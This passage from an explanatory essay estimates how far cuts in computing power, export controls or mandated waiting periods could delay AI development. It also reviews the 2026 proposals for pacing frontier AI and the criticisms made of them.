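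A country has more influence abroad if it controls something that foreign researchers need. Nielsen cites ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2024. Nielsen thinks copying ASML's technology might take well over a decade. American medical implant research shrank when a few suppliers withdrew, but foreign competitors found other sources, so controlling a supply gives a country influence abroad only while the monopoly lasts.

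### How long would a cut delay AI?

AI is a useful example because many of the people developing it have proposed slowing it down. It may also be unusually hard to slow. In 2022, Maas pointed out that restraint has been easier when a technology had no profitable uses until it was finished, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these features were weak or absent in AI.

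The delay formula from the previous section can show roughly how long a delay a cut in computing power would cause. The delay is ln(1 / (1 − c)) divided by the growth rate, where c is the fraction cut. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous growth rate of about 0.92. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The total capacity of all chips grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

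The table assumes that only computing power limits AI progress, that most of the necessary computing is still to come, and that the cut is permanent but doesn't change the growth rate.

| Lasting cut in computing power | Delay at 2.5-fold growth a year | Delay at sixfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

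Halving the number of chips would cause a nine-month delay at the current growth rate, because computing power doubles every nine months. The real delay could be much shorter, since AI companies also find ways to get more from the same chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. If better algorithms doubled the value of each chip every year, effective computing power would grow fivefold a year, and the delay would be only about five months. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cut could also slow algorithmic progress and lengthen the delay.

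Progress may also be speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent analysis by the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If the whole field sped up as much, any given cut would gain roughly half as much time.

The United States could have a large effect on its own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the United States halved its share and nobody else bought the chips, world computing power would fall by 36 percent, causing a delay of about six months. If other countries bought half of those chips, the delay would be less than three months.

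World totals matter less if the danger comes from whichever country develops a hazardous capability first. If American computing power stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up from these shares in a little over two years. It might take longer if China couldn't get enough advanced chips, or less time if its researchers found better algorithms.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

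Paying AI companies to work on something else would be very expensive. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies take in the $1.5 billion pledged for pneumococcal vaccines in less than six days. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A funder could still pay for useful safety research with far less, but could hardly outbid the industry for most of its researchers.

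The main proposals in 2026 therefore relied on limits rather than rewards. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

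In the simple calculation above, a lasting cut of about 14 to 20 percent in computing power would cause the same delay as one such wait. If the rule applied to four models in a row, the waits would total eight to twelve months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has several drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. If a limit covered only loss, a company could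 keep making its models more capable through that second stage without reaching the limit.

Any limit also depends on somebody being able to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep such information secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

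According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The concern is reasonable, since a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one, and the heads of several leading AI companies had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. However, the waiting period would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, so it could help their rivals catch up, including foreign rivals that a national law might not cover.
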